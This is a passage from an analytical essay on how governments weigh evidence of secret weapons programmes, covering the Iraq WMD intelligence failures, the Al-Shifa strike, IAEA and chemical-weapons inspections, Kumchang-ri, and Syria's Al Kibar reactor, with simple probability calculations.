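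Suppose that a second source, as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, examines the 180 accused states. It reports programmes in 81 of the 90 guilty states and 9 of the 90 innocent ones, so the probability that a state accused by both sources has a programme rises to 90 percent. If the second report came from the same source as the first, it would add almost nothing, because a source that was wrong the first time will usually repeat the mistake.

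Many cases fall between these two. If there is an even chance that the second source is only repeating the first, its report raises the probability from 50 to 63 percent.

| Evidence | Starting from 10 percent | Starting from 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 50 percent | 8 percent |
| A second report from the same source | about 50 percent | about 8 percent |
| A second report that has an even chance of being a copy | 63 percent | 14 percent |
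| A second, independent report | 90 percent | 45 percent |

Analysts rarely know these numbers, because nobody has a reliable count of covert programmes and a source's accuracy is a matter of judgement. But the calculation shows that they need to ask how plausible the accusation was beforehand, how often such a report would appear if the accusation were false, and whether two reports have a common origin. American analysts answered the last two questions badly in the case of Iraq.

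### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a subject. As the Senate Intelligence Committee described the process in 2004, officials draft a text, the agencies argue over it, and any agency that still disagrees can add a dissent. Outside experts usually review the result. The process typically takes three to six months. Senators asked for an estimate on Iraq in September 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the use of force, and the agencies produced it in about three weeks.

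In the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They had high confidence that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs".

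Three agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, and considered the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's new drone was mainly for reconnaissance, because it was so small. The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, doubted that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

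The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, citing other purchases, the activities of Iraqi scientists and the reports about uranium. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The two agencies therefore reached the same conclusion, but each rejected an essential part of the other's reasoning, and the phrase "most agencies" hid this disagreement. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

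### The aluminium tubes

The argument over the tubes began in 2001, when the agencies obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA thought the strong alloy and exact specifications pointed to centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, supported the CIA by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

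The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The alloy was also common in rockets, and manufacturers in at least fourteen other countries had used it. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

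The tubes could have worked in a centrifuge, but not well. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000. The department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever operated so many.

After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraqi engineers had set the exact specifications to make their rockets more accurate, and that some had tightened them to satisfy a demanding boss. A few details remained odd, since Iraq was also accepting rougher tubes made in Iraq. But the investigators found no sign that Iraq had designed a centrifuge to fit the tubes.

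The CIA's basic mistake was to ask whether the tubes fitted its theory that they were for centrifuges, without asking how well they fitted the alternative, that they were for rockets. Almost any strong tube of about the right size could go into a crude centrifuge, so being usable in one did little to distinguish the two explanations. An exact match with a rocket already in Iraq's arsenal would be a remarkable coincidence if the tubes were for anything else.

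### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons factories came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. Germany's foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans interview him. The defence officials who handled the reports considered themselves a mere "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was telling the truth.

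In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim to several sources. Three other people had described mobile facilities, but each had supplied only one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it. Another took back his story in 2003.

The Americans had warnings about Curveball himself. The one American who met him before the war, in May 2000, noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the German service told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, and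 that the service would deny saying so.

CIA officials argued about Curveball at a meeting in December 2002. A weapons analyst defended him because his reports were detailed and technically sound, and because other evidence confirmed some of the places he described. An operations officer replied that he might have taken technical details from public sources, and that the other evidence showed only that he had been to those places, not that anyone had made weapons there. The analyst prevailed. Senior officials later disagreed about who had heard the doubts, but nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell before he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

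The reports should have counted for little, as the earlier calculation shows. Suppose there was an even chance that Curveball was a fabricator who would have told the same story whatever the truth, and that if he wasn't, he was as accurate as the source in the example. His account would then raise a 10 percent probability to about 16 percent, rather than to 50 percent as in the example. Another 99 reports from him would hardly change that figure unless some of them could be checked.

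Travel records eventually showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq at the time of the weapons-site accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May, more than a year after the invasion. Two analysts who had pressed their managers to correct the agency's assessments said they were told to leave their unit.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained the purported text of a contract for 500 tons. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger, where a former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract. But the former prime minister also described meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he believed wanted to discuss uranium, so the trip did not settle the matter.

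An Italian journalist gave the documents behind the story to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon expressed serious doubts about them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months and continued to repeat the claim. When the IAEA received copies in early 2003, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but July 7 fell on a Friday that year.

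President Bush cited British intelligence about African uranium in his State of the Union address. A British inquiry later defended the British claim on the grounds that it also rested on other intelligence. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a 2001 record showing that a Ugandan businessman had offered to sell Iraq uranium and that Iraqi diplomats had turned him down because of the sanctions.

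### What the inquiries blamed

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had given up the suspected weapons years before the war. The CIA at first identified trailers that American troops found in 2003 as mobile weapons factories, but they were for making hydrogen. Saddam Hussein wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted his enemies to think he was strong, much like the bluffing state in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Even his generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons.

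The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The committee also blamed "groupthink", the tendency of a group to adopt a shared belief and stop questioning it. The WMD Commission, often called Robb–Silberman after its chairmen, agreed that the analysis was poor and added that the agencies had collected far too little information.

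In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler examined the dossier on Iraq that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002. The committee found that the dossier went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them, according to PBS NewsHour (2004). The Independent reported that Butler called it a "serious failing" that the government left out intelligence officials' warnings about the limits of their evidence.

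The Iraq Inquiry (2016), under Sir John Chilcot, was more critical of the politicians. It found that ministers had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", as quoted in The Conversation. British officials had also never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. The WMD Commission had found the same omission in Washington, where the agencies produced no paper on that possibility in twelve years.

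The inquiries differed most over political pressure. The WMD Commission found no evidence that pressure had changed any analyst's judgement, while the Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought it had been "unusually intense". These findings are not quite contradictory, because the commission asked whether officials had made analysts alter their conclusions. But it relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and people may not notice or admit that they have adjusted their views to suit their superiors. The Energy Department analyst's remark suggests that at least one agency considered how its judgement would look before a war.

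The commission also had no mandate to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence. A later Senate report did, and found that the intelligence available at the time did not support some of the Bush administration's claims, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The agencies were partly responsible for the public's false impression too. Their secret estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public version, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omitted the words "We judge that".

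### The strike on Al-Shifa

The evidence against Iraq consisted of hundreds of reports, but four years earlier the United States had bombed a factory in Sudan largely because of one soil sample. On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum and killed a watchman. The Clinton administration said the plant had links to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent.

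An agent working for the CIA had collected the soil near the plant in December 1997. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. American officials said that EMPTA had no known commercial use. Outside chemists replied that EMPTA had possible uses in research, and that a laboratory might mistake certain pesticide residues for it.

Even if the laboratory was right, the result did not show that the plant had made or stored the chemical. The agent had reportedly taken the soil from outside the plant's boundary. Investigators normally keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a sample, so that others can rule out tampering and mix-ups. The United States never published one for the Al-Shifa sample or released any of the soil for independent testing.

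American officials also did not know who owned the plant when they chose to bomb it. Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born businessman, had bought it in March 1998, after the agent collected the soil. The US government froze about $24 million of his money after the strike, then released it in 1999 when he sued. A chemist working for Idris's lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. This finding is weak evidence of innocence, because Idris had an interest in the result and the samples were taken after the explosion.

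The officials responsible for the strike on Al-Shifa continued to defend it. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by the plant's owners because it regarded the decision to strike as a political question, so no judge ruled on the evidence. Someone may have handled EMPTA near the plant, but the public evidence does not make it probable that Al-Shifa was a chemical weapons factory.

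The United States had eight months between collecting the soil and firing the missiles, during which it could have sought a second sample from a different collector and had a different laboratory test it. A positive result would have served as the independent report that raises the probability from 50 to 90 percent in the earlier example. If the test had found nothing, the United States might not have attacked the plant.

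### The programmes that intelligence missed

Before the Gulf War, American intelligence had made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Inspectors then discovered that it had been working on several methods of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Analysts had not expected a state to choose such a method.

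They underestimated the biological programme even more. Before the war, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after inspectors confronted it with import records and Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq began to admit that it had made about 30,000 litres and loaded some of it into bombs and missile warheads.

The Soviet Union concealed a much larger programme for longer. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, and then expanded its secret work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The treaty had no inspectors. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible.

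Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier considered the meat explanation plausible, showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on a single day.

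A rule against trusting a single defector would have protected the United States from Curveball, but it would also have made Britain ignore Pasechnik. The British could question Pasechnik themselves and knew that his job had given him access to what he described. British and American experts visited some of the Soviet institutes he had described in 1991, and Ken Alibek, another senior defector, confirmed much of Pasechnik's account the next year. The Americans had none of these advantages with Curveball.

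### Errors that keep recurring

The analysts habitually treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. A CIA memorandum about the mobile factories, for example, said that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". The analysts do not seem to have considered that the factories might not exist.

A search that finds nothing may be only weak evidence that a programme does not exist, but it should not normally make the programme seem more likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a programme, and a search would detect a real one nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1 percent. If the state conceals its work so well that the search would detect a real programme only one time in five, the probability falls only to about 8 percent. Skill at concealment is therefore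 a good reason to keep suspecting a state after a search finds nothing, but not to suspect it more than before.

Circular reporting is harder to notice, because it looks like agreement. Allied intelligence services exchange reports without naming their sources, so several governments can rely on the same person and each take the others' conclusions as confirmation. The WMD Commission thought this partly explained why so many Western services had agreed about Iraq. The same thing happened within Washington, where the president's daily briefing could repeat one source's claims until they seemed well established.

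Analysts also built new judgements on old ones and forgot how uncertain the old ones were. One chemical weapons specialist told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's fabricated reports about biological weapons then changed their minds. He had said nothing about chemical weapons, but they reasoned that a state hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

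Political leaders can distort the use of intelligence without altering its content. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, argues that American intelligence had little influence on the decision to attack Iran that year. It also reports that, after the American strikes of June 2025, a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by months instead of years. The administration disagreed and removed the agency's director, apparently because the assessment had contradicted it. If that was the reason, analysts may now be more reluctant to report unwelcome findings.

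### Whether the remedies work

Reformers have mostly recommended that analysts consider other explanations, record their disagreements and let outsiders check their work. ICD 203 requires American analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to separate their assumptions from their evidence. It also requires them to describe how reliable their sources are, which might have exposed how much of the germ-weapons case depended on Curveball.

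The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a well-known technique for considering alternatives, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations, compare every piece of evidence with each of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Applying it to the tubes would have made the CIA look up the rocket specifications it had declined to collect.

Tests of the technique have been discouraging. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami found that intelligence analysts trained in it estimated probabilities slightly less accurately than analysts who were not. The error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts. This was a small experiment on an artificial problem with a known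 answer, so it does not show that considering alternatives is useless. In Iraq, nobody had written down the alternative that mattered, though the WMD Commission doubted that considering it would have led analysts to the right conclusion.

The Iraqi case better supports recording dissent. The State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force were each closer to the truth than the majority on the points they disputed. But the State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, and nobody dissented from the central claim that it had chemical and biological ones. The dissents also had little effect. The bureau's doubts that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa appeared in an annex near the end of a 90-page document, and many readers of such estimates do not get past the summary.

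Analysts also need to feel safe disagreeing. In a 2004 survey, 23 percent of staff in the CIA's analytical directorate said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The figure was 17 percent in the unit that had championed Curveball, so the problem was not limited to the people who worked on Iraq.

Outside review has a mixed record. The IAEA, which had no need to defend an earlier American judgement, recognised the Niger documents as forgeries almost at once and was right about the tubes. But in 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, access to its intelligence on the Soviet Union, and the panel overestimated several Soviet weapons programmes. Its organisers had chosen members who already thought the CIA was underestimating the threat. The WMD Commission therefore recommended reviewers who would challenge the prevailing view from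 any direction, not only by taking a harder line.

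## Testing a suspicion by inspection

Intelligence analysts mostly judge a suspected building from the outside. Inspectors can go in, measure the rooms, take samples and question the people who work there, and the accused state gets a chance to explain what they find. If the inspectors work for an international body rather than the accuser, other governments have more reason to believe them. But inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA looks for secret nuclear sites partly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites.

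### How nuclear inspections work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state first declares its nuclear material and the layout of its nuclear plants, and must then report any changes.

Inspectors test these declarations on routine visits. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, they compare a plant's records with the state's reports, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They normally give at least a week's notice, or 24 hours if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, though they can make some visits unannounced. On routine visits, they can go only to agreed points in the plant. These inspections are good at showing that declared material is missing but poor at finding a plant that the state never declared.

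To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | the same |
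| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantities allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not the smallest amounts that could explode. The times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium as 440.9 kilograms. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

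Environmental sampling can reveal work that a state has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse single particles from the cloths, each about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium, a particle of highly enriched uranium needs explaining. The explanation may be innocent, since second-hand equipment can carry particles from its previous owner.

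The sampling rules guard against several of the doubts raised about the soil from Al-Shifa. Inspectors work at least in pairs, use kits packed in a clean room, and take several wipes from the same place. They can also wipe their own hands and clothes before they go in, so that the laboratory can tell whether they brought in any particles it finds.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol, which states may choose to accept. A state that accepts it declares more, including its research and its manufacture of nuclear equipment, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places. Inspectors must give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, but if they are already at a nuclear site, they can usually ask to see another building there at two hours' notice. The state can insist on managed access, which lets it protect commercial secrets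 or weapons-related information as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

The IAEA can also request a special inspection if it finds a state's information inadequate. Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, counts only two attempts. In 1992 the IAEA checked plutonium experiments that Romania's fallen communist government had never reported. In 1993 North Korea refused the agency's request for a special inspection.

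Even a successful inspection system leaves some doubt. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 places. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), 137 states had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, but the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

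### From a finding to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it "shall" report the state to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*). In practice, reporting is not automatic. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not vote to report it until September 2026. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, had counted six cases of non-compliance by then.

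The IAEA defines non-compliance only as a violation of a state's safeguards agreement, which could mean anything from poor bookkeeping to a hidden reactor. Its statute sets no standard of proof, and the Board's members are governments that vote with their own interests in mind. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a state to the Security Council when the agency is merely "not able to verify" that no material has gone into weapons.

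### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more forceful procedure. A member that suspects another can ask the treaty's Executive Council to help clear up the matter and can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accused state may negotiate the perimeter of the site and cover sensitive equipment, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

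No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW, which would send the inspectors, held a practice inspection in the United States in 2001. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. The voting rule favours the accuser, so the patron could not block an inspection alone, and accusers are probably deterred by the political consequences of asking. They also risk embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state cleaned the site before they arrived. That state could then cite the result for years.

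*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead they bombed three sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. An inspection could have tested whether the sites had anything to do with chemical weapons. An accuser that skips a quick and lawful test of its claim should expect others to trust the claim less.

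### What a clean result proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has a hidden plant, and that each visit by inspectors has a 20 percent chance of finding a real one. Each visit then has an 80 percent chance of missing a real plant. The chance that ten independent visits all miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so ten visits have about an 89 percent chance of finding it.

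Out of 1,000 states under the same suspicion, 500 have no plant, and all of them pass the ten visits. The other 500 have a plant, and about 54 of them also pass. A state that passes therefore has a 54 in 554 chance of having a plant, or about 10 percent.

| Clean visits | Chance of finding a real plant | Suspicion left, starting from 50 percent | Suspicion left, starting from 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
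| 1 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 76 percent |
| 5 | 67 percent | 25 percent | 57 percent |
| 10 | 89 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 | 99 percent | 1 percent | 4 percent |

A government that would bomb the plant at a 25 percent probability that the suspicion is true should hold back after ten clean visits if it initially put the probability at 50 percent, but not necessarily if it started at 80 percent. People who disagreed before an inspection can therefore reasonably still disagree afterwards. A government that followed Cheney's one percent rule and started at 50 percent would need 21 clean visits before holding back.

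The calculation fails if the visits share a weakness. Suppose there is an even chance that the plant, if it exists, is somewhere the inspectors will never go. Ten clean visits then lower the suspicion only from 50 percent to about 36 percent, and further visits to the same places can never bring it below 33 percent. Inspections in Iraq before 1991 had this kind of weakness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, a single IAEA inspector came twice a year, announced long in advance and accompanied everywhere by an Iraqi official. The agency learned almost nothing about the undeclared buildings from satisfactory visits to Iraq's declared material.

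Moving equipment has the same effect. A state that learns of one visit in time to empty a building can probably learn of the next one too, so ten inspections that find nothing may all have failed for the same reason. Large plants are hard to move, and enriching uranium tends to leave particles behind, but a van could carry away a few computers or a small laboratory. Inspectors can also fail to reach the place they asked for. The Washington Institute reports that on some visits in Iran, IAEA inspectors went without satellite positioning equipment to avoid seeming mistrustful, so they could not be sure that their hosts had taken them to the right site.

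Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, while earlier and weaker ones repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This record is encouraging, but it would not include undiscovered failures.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, workers had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and some analysts thought that nearby dams and a pipeline would supply cooling water. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department official who had travelled widely in North Korea, pointed out that the country used underground buildings for many purposes. He also thought that American intelligence officials had leaked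 the story to influence policy, and he recommended an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

North Korea turned down the American request in November 1998. It said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it dropped the demand and agreed to let Americans in. The United States promised a potato-growing project and continued to send large amounts of food aid, which it described as purely humanitarian.

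Fourteen American officials and experts examined the site that May. After an initial tour, they spent two days underground, choosing their own route and measuring and filming every tunnel. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces their findings. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The American report, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

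The visits showed that the tunnels were empty but not what North Korea had meant to put there, because construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would normally arrive, as the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, acknowledged. Nor did they rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. But the accusation in 1998 was about Kumchang-ri, and a strike there would have destroyed empty tunnels and might have started a war.

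### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. It declared Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and required a full account of its weapons programmes within 30 days. Iraq delivered a declaration on 7 December. Less than two weeks later the chief inspectors told the Council the declaration was inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

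Inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003, two days before the invasion. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC (2003) told the Council that its teams arrived without notice, almost always got in promptly, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known they were coming.

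The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the totals.

| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites | 411 | 148 |
| Sites not inspected before | 88 | 27 |

UNMOVIC found 231 illegal missile engines and supervised the destruction of 72 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. It also found 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical agents, and no more than a litre of a chemical used to make mustard gas. It found no mobile weapons factories. The IAEA found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

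The inspectors had less success accounting for the old weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed them but lacked records of some of the destruction. For example, it dug up the remains of bombs built to carry germs, which together with earlier finds accounted for 128 of the 157 it said it had destroyed. Inspectors wanted private interviews with 54 scientists and got 14. Blix reported that the list of unresolved questions had not shrunk, but warned against concluding that a weapon existed "just because it is unaccounted for" (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

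It was reasonable to make Iraq explain what had happened to its old weapons. Iraq had owned them, had lied about them for years and controlled whatever records survived. This was a fairer demand than requiring a state with no such history to prove that it had no weapons. Iraq's failure to account for the weapons could justify more inspections or continued sanctions, but it was weak evidence that they still existed, because a government that had destroyed them in secret without keeping proper records would have failed in the same way.

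The clean inspections should still have reduced the suspicion. Suppose an official had been 90 percent sure that Iraq had active programmes, and thought inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding them within four months if they existed. If inspectors found nothing in that time, the official should have been about 64 percent sure. A second four months with the same chance of detection and no discovery would have lowered that to about 26 percent. Blix had told the Security Council on 7 March that the main remaining tasks would take months, not years.

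The Congressional Research Service observed that judgements of Iraq's compliance may have relied less on "thresholds of evidence" than on assumptions about whether inspections worked. Anyone who assumed that Iraq could hide everything from inspectors had little reason to ask for inspections. Governments were also alleged to have withheld some useful intelligence from the inspectors. If so, they had weakened the test and had little basis for blaming the inspectors for looking in the wrong places.

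### Whether refusal is evidence of guilt

A refusal should raise suspicion to the extent that guilty states refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a programme, and nine in ten guilty states would refuse an inspection. A refusal then raises the probability to 17 percent if half of innocent states would also refuse, and to 67 percent if one in twenty would.

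North Korea's record shows why the second assumption is risky. It refused the special inspection in 1993, when the IAEA already had evidence that it was hiding how much plutonium it had made. Five years later it refused access to Kumchang-ri, although the tunnels there were empty. It may have wanted payment for access, or it may have objected to foreigners inspecting the site. States also refuse inspections to protect industrial secrets or, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, to keep an enemy uncertain about what weapons they have. Iran says that safe access to the nuclear sites bombed in 2025 is "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

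The IAEA lists denial of access as a possible "anomaly", meaning something that might arise because material was diverted or might simply prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. If a state has promised access, refusing it is also a breach, and other governments may be able to respond with countermeasures without proving that a weapons programme exists.

Fear of espionage can be a serious reason for refusing inspection. In the 1990s inspectors in Iraq had the right to go anywhere at any time, and UN member states supplied them with intelligence. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors and repeatedly accused them of spying. Some of them were spying. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams, without the UN agency's knowledge, to listen to Iraq's military.

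Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection could still endanger a state even if every inspector were honest. To be sure that the state is keeping an agreement, its rival needs to see a good deal of its military activity, which may also reveal where the weapons are, how well the state could defend itself and when to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure the rival without leaving the state dangerously exposed. Coe and Vaynman argue that no such level existed for Iraq after the Gulf War. An inspector who could search a presidential compound for documents would also learn how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him, which was a danger to him because the United States wanted him removed from power.

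The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. Both countries could accept this exposure because they had enough weapons, some of them on submarines, to retaliate even if the other knew where the bases were. A weaker state that fears invasion has no such protection, so its refusal to allow inspections is less reliable evidence that it is hiding a programme.

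An accuser can make a refusal more informative by asking for access that an innocent state could safely give. It could propose inspectors from countries the state trusts, limit the visit to one building, let the state cover unrelated equipment, and keep the raw data from its own military. If the state still refuses, fear of espionage is a much less convincing explanation. The accuser learns little from a refusal if it demands access to any site at any time while threatening to overthrow the government.

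## Telling a capability from a weapons programme: Syria and Iran

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a device that will make it explode, and a government that has decided to build one. Evidence about the material is usually the easiest to get, because the plants are large and inspectors can weigh what they produce. Work on the device needs only a few ordinary buildings, and a leader's decision may leave no trace outsiders can find. Governments have therefore often used good evidence about material to support claims about weapons, intentions or timing. American intelligence agencies assessed these claims separately when they examined a Syrian reactor in 2007, but American and Israeli leaders often conflated them when arguing for an attack on Iran.

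### The reactor at Al Kibar

In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs from inside a building at Al Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. American analysts concluded that the building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, they found that the reactor's configuration resembled that of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which had made plutonium for weapons. They also considered other uses. The site had no power lines or switching equipment, so it was probably not for generating electricity, and the reactor was less suited to research than facilities Syria had already made public. The CIA had not made this kind of comparison when it assessed Iraq's aluminium tubes.

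The agencies had high confidence that Syria meant to produce plutonium but low confidence that it was developing weapons. One reason for the low confidence, 6abc reported in 2008, was that the site had no reprocessing plant, which Syria would have needed to extract plutonium from used fuel. Low confidence did not mean that the analysts thought a weapons programme was unlikely. A secret reactor designed to make plutonium has few plausible uses other than making weapons.

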